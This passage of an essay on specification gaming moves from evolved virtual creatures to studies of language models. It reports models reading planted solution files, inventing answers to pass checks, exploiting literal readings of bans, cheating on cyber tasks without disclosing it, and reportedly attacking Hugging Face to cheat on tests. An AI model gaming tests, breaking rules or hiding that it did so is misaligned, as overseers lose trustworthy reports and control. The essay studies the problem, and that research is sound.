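4. The score rises either way, so people who look only at the numbers may take a failure for a success.

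Krčah's case illustrates all of this, but it best shows the gap between score and goal, which appeared with both of his formulas.

The easiest route can only mean the one easiest to reach from designs already in the population, since most creatures in the first set of experiments really jumped, even though a tall enough tower would have beaten them. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a stronger one finds, so the correctness of the score matters more as algorithms improve. Krčah was working on such an improvement, Hierarchical NEAT, but Lehman and colleagues don't say whether it produced towers and flips more often than the standard algorithm.

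Krčah's case gives one example of a patch that led to a new exploit. Scoring the block that started lowest removed the tower's advantage but rewarded the pole flip instead. The collection includes a longer series of patches by Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Selection then favoured programs that stopped copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria randomised the inputs, and programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some escaped deletion. Finally, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent, which worked.

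Ofria's success is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which patching never ends. Punch's physicists, however, fixed their model once, got another physically impossible result and gave up. Krakovna has argued that a long list of loopholes helps because people who see only one tend to reply that somebody could simply close it, and that reply is less convincing when they have seen fifty.

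Krčah's numbers were suspicious, but he had to watch the creatures to find out why. *EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, 2026) includes a supervisor's account of a case with less warning, in which a student was evolving virtual soft robots. The best score started low, rose over the generations and levelled off, as in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video. It showed the robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation, so such exploits evidently still occur, 32 years after Sims's leapers.

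### Objections

The organisers chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The 90 submissions came from people who had an anecdote to report, and the number of uneventful experiments is unknown. Lehman and colleagues' informed opinion is that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, and they suggest a survey to measure how often such surprises occur.

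Some uses of the anecdotes don't require knowing how often specification gaming happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a sensible-looking score can fail, and the publishing habits that Lehman and colleagues describe suggest that many cases never reach print. The objection does hold against anyone who cites Krčah as evidence that specification gaming is frequent.

Another complaint is that words like "cheat" and "exploit" suggest a motive. Evolution has no intentions, and the creatures didn't know what Krčah wanted. But the argument requires only that something selects on the score. For example, GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, and researchers scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. This would be sabotage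 if a person did it, but here it required only random variation and a badly written test. Because such results don't require intent, the evolved creatures can't support claims that AI systems deceive people or plan against them.

Krčah found the pole flip by watching it, and a small change to the formula would have removed most of the problem, as a sceptic might also point out. But movement is unusually easy to check by eye. In another anecdote, in which Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, spotting the problem took expertise. The results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept.

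For language models, the nearest thing to a video is a record of the model's actions and written reasoning, which can be incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating if they left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. CyberScoop reported that every model AISI tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. The models didn't reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and it was often missing from their written reasoning.

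### Do toy simulations say anything about language models?

Unlike a virtual creature, a language model learns from enormous amounts of text and can follow written instructions. It would be reasonable to doubt that we can learn much about one by studying the other. More anecdotes about creatures can't resolve that doubt, so researchers have had to measure the models directly.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did so with 89 programming and system-administration tasks. In each task they left a folder named "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests used for grading. Monitoring software logged any access to those files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a model had taken the shortcut. They ran five models on every task under five conditions, from no warning at all to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage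 of completed runs in which the model accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
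| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The "no warning" column is the hardest to interpret. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicated that models should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, but it was far from concealed cheating because the model said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The rates could also be too low, because the monitoring detects only the planted shortcuts.

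The results in the other columns resemble Krčah's experience with patches. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four models but did not work on Gemini. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, but a designer can do that only after finding the loophole, just as Krčah could penalise towers only after he had seen one. GLM-5.2 took even a precise ban literally. Told not to read the folder's contents, it ran the solution and test scripts and then reasoned that the instruction did not prohibit running them.

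Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks. This fits the idea that a system is more likely to take a shortcut when the intended solution is difficult, as jumping was for the creatures.

Krčah's algorithm bred creatures using the same score they gamed, whereas Roth and colleagues tested models that had already been trained. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) come closer to Krčah's case in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, which compares models before and after reinforcement learning. They built eight settings that a model could game. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. An automatic check accepted any answer in the right format, so a model could pass by inventing an answer and not mentioning that the file was empty.

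Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, and in every pair the version with more reinforcement learning gamed the settings more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%). This supports the view that optimising for scores encourages gaming, even on tasks outside the training. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the earlier models struggled with the complicated settings and may have been unable to game them. The researchers also can't tell how much of the gaming in the leading commercial models comes from exploits that earned rewards in training and how much from a general style of reasoning.

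Krčah's creatures could not recognise a shortcut or ignore a rule, so the case does not help explain why an AI model would do either. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a device's past values instead of learning the general pattern. Two language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of the results as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, the record showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the hacking runs that Prasad and colleagues examined, for example by naming the shortcut. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

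The newer studies don't supply a single rate to replace the one missing for the creatures either. How often a model games a task evidently depends a great deal on the task. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on one and at most 2% on the other.

It is also unclear whether better models game specifications more often. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, finds mixed evidence on frequency but a clear rise in sophistication. The early examples in the review are simple cases from DeepMind's 2020 article, including the robot that slid instead of walking. The latest is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat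 on the tests they had been assigned. Krčah's creatures could not affect anything outside their simulation, so they are no guide to that kind of harm.
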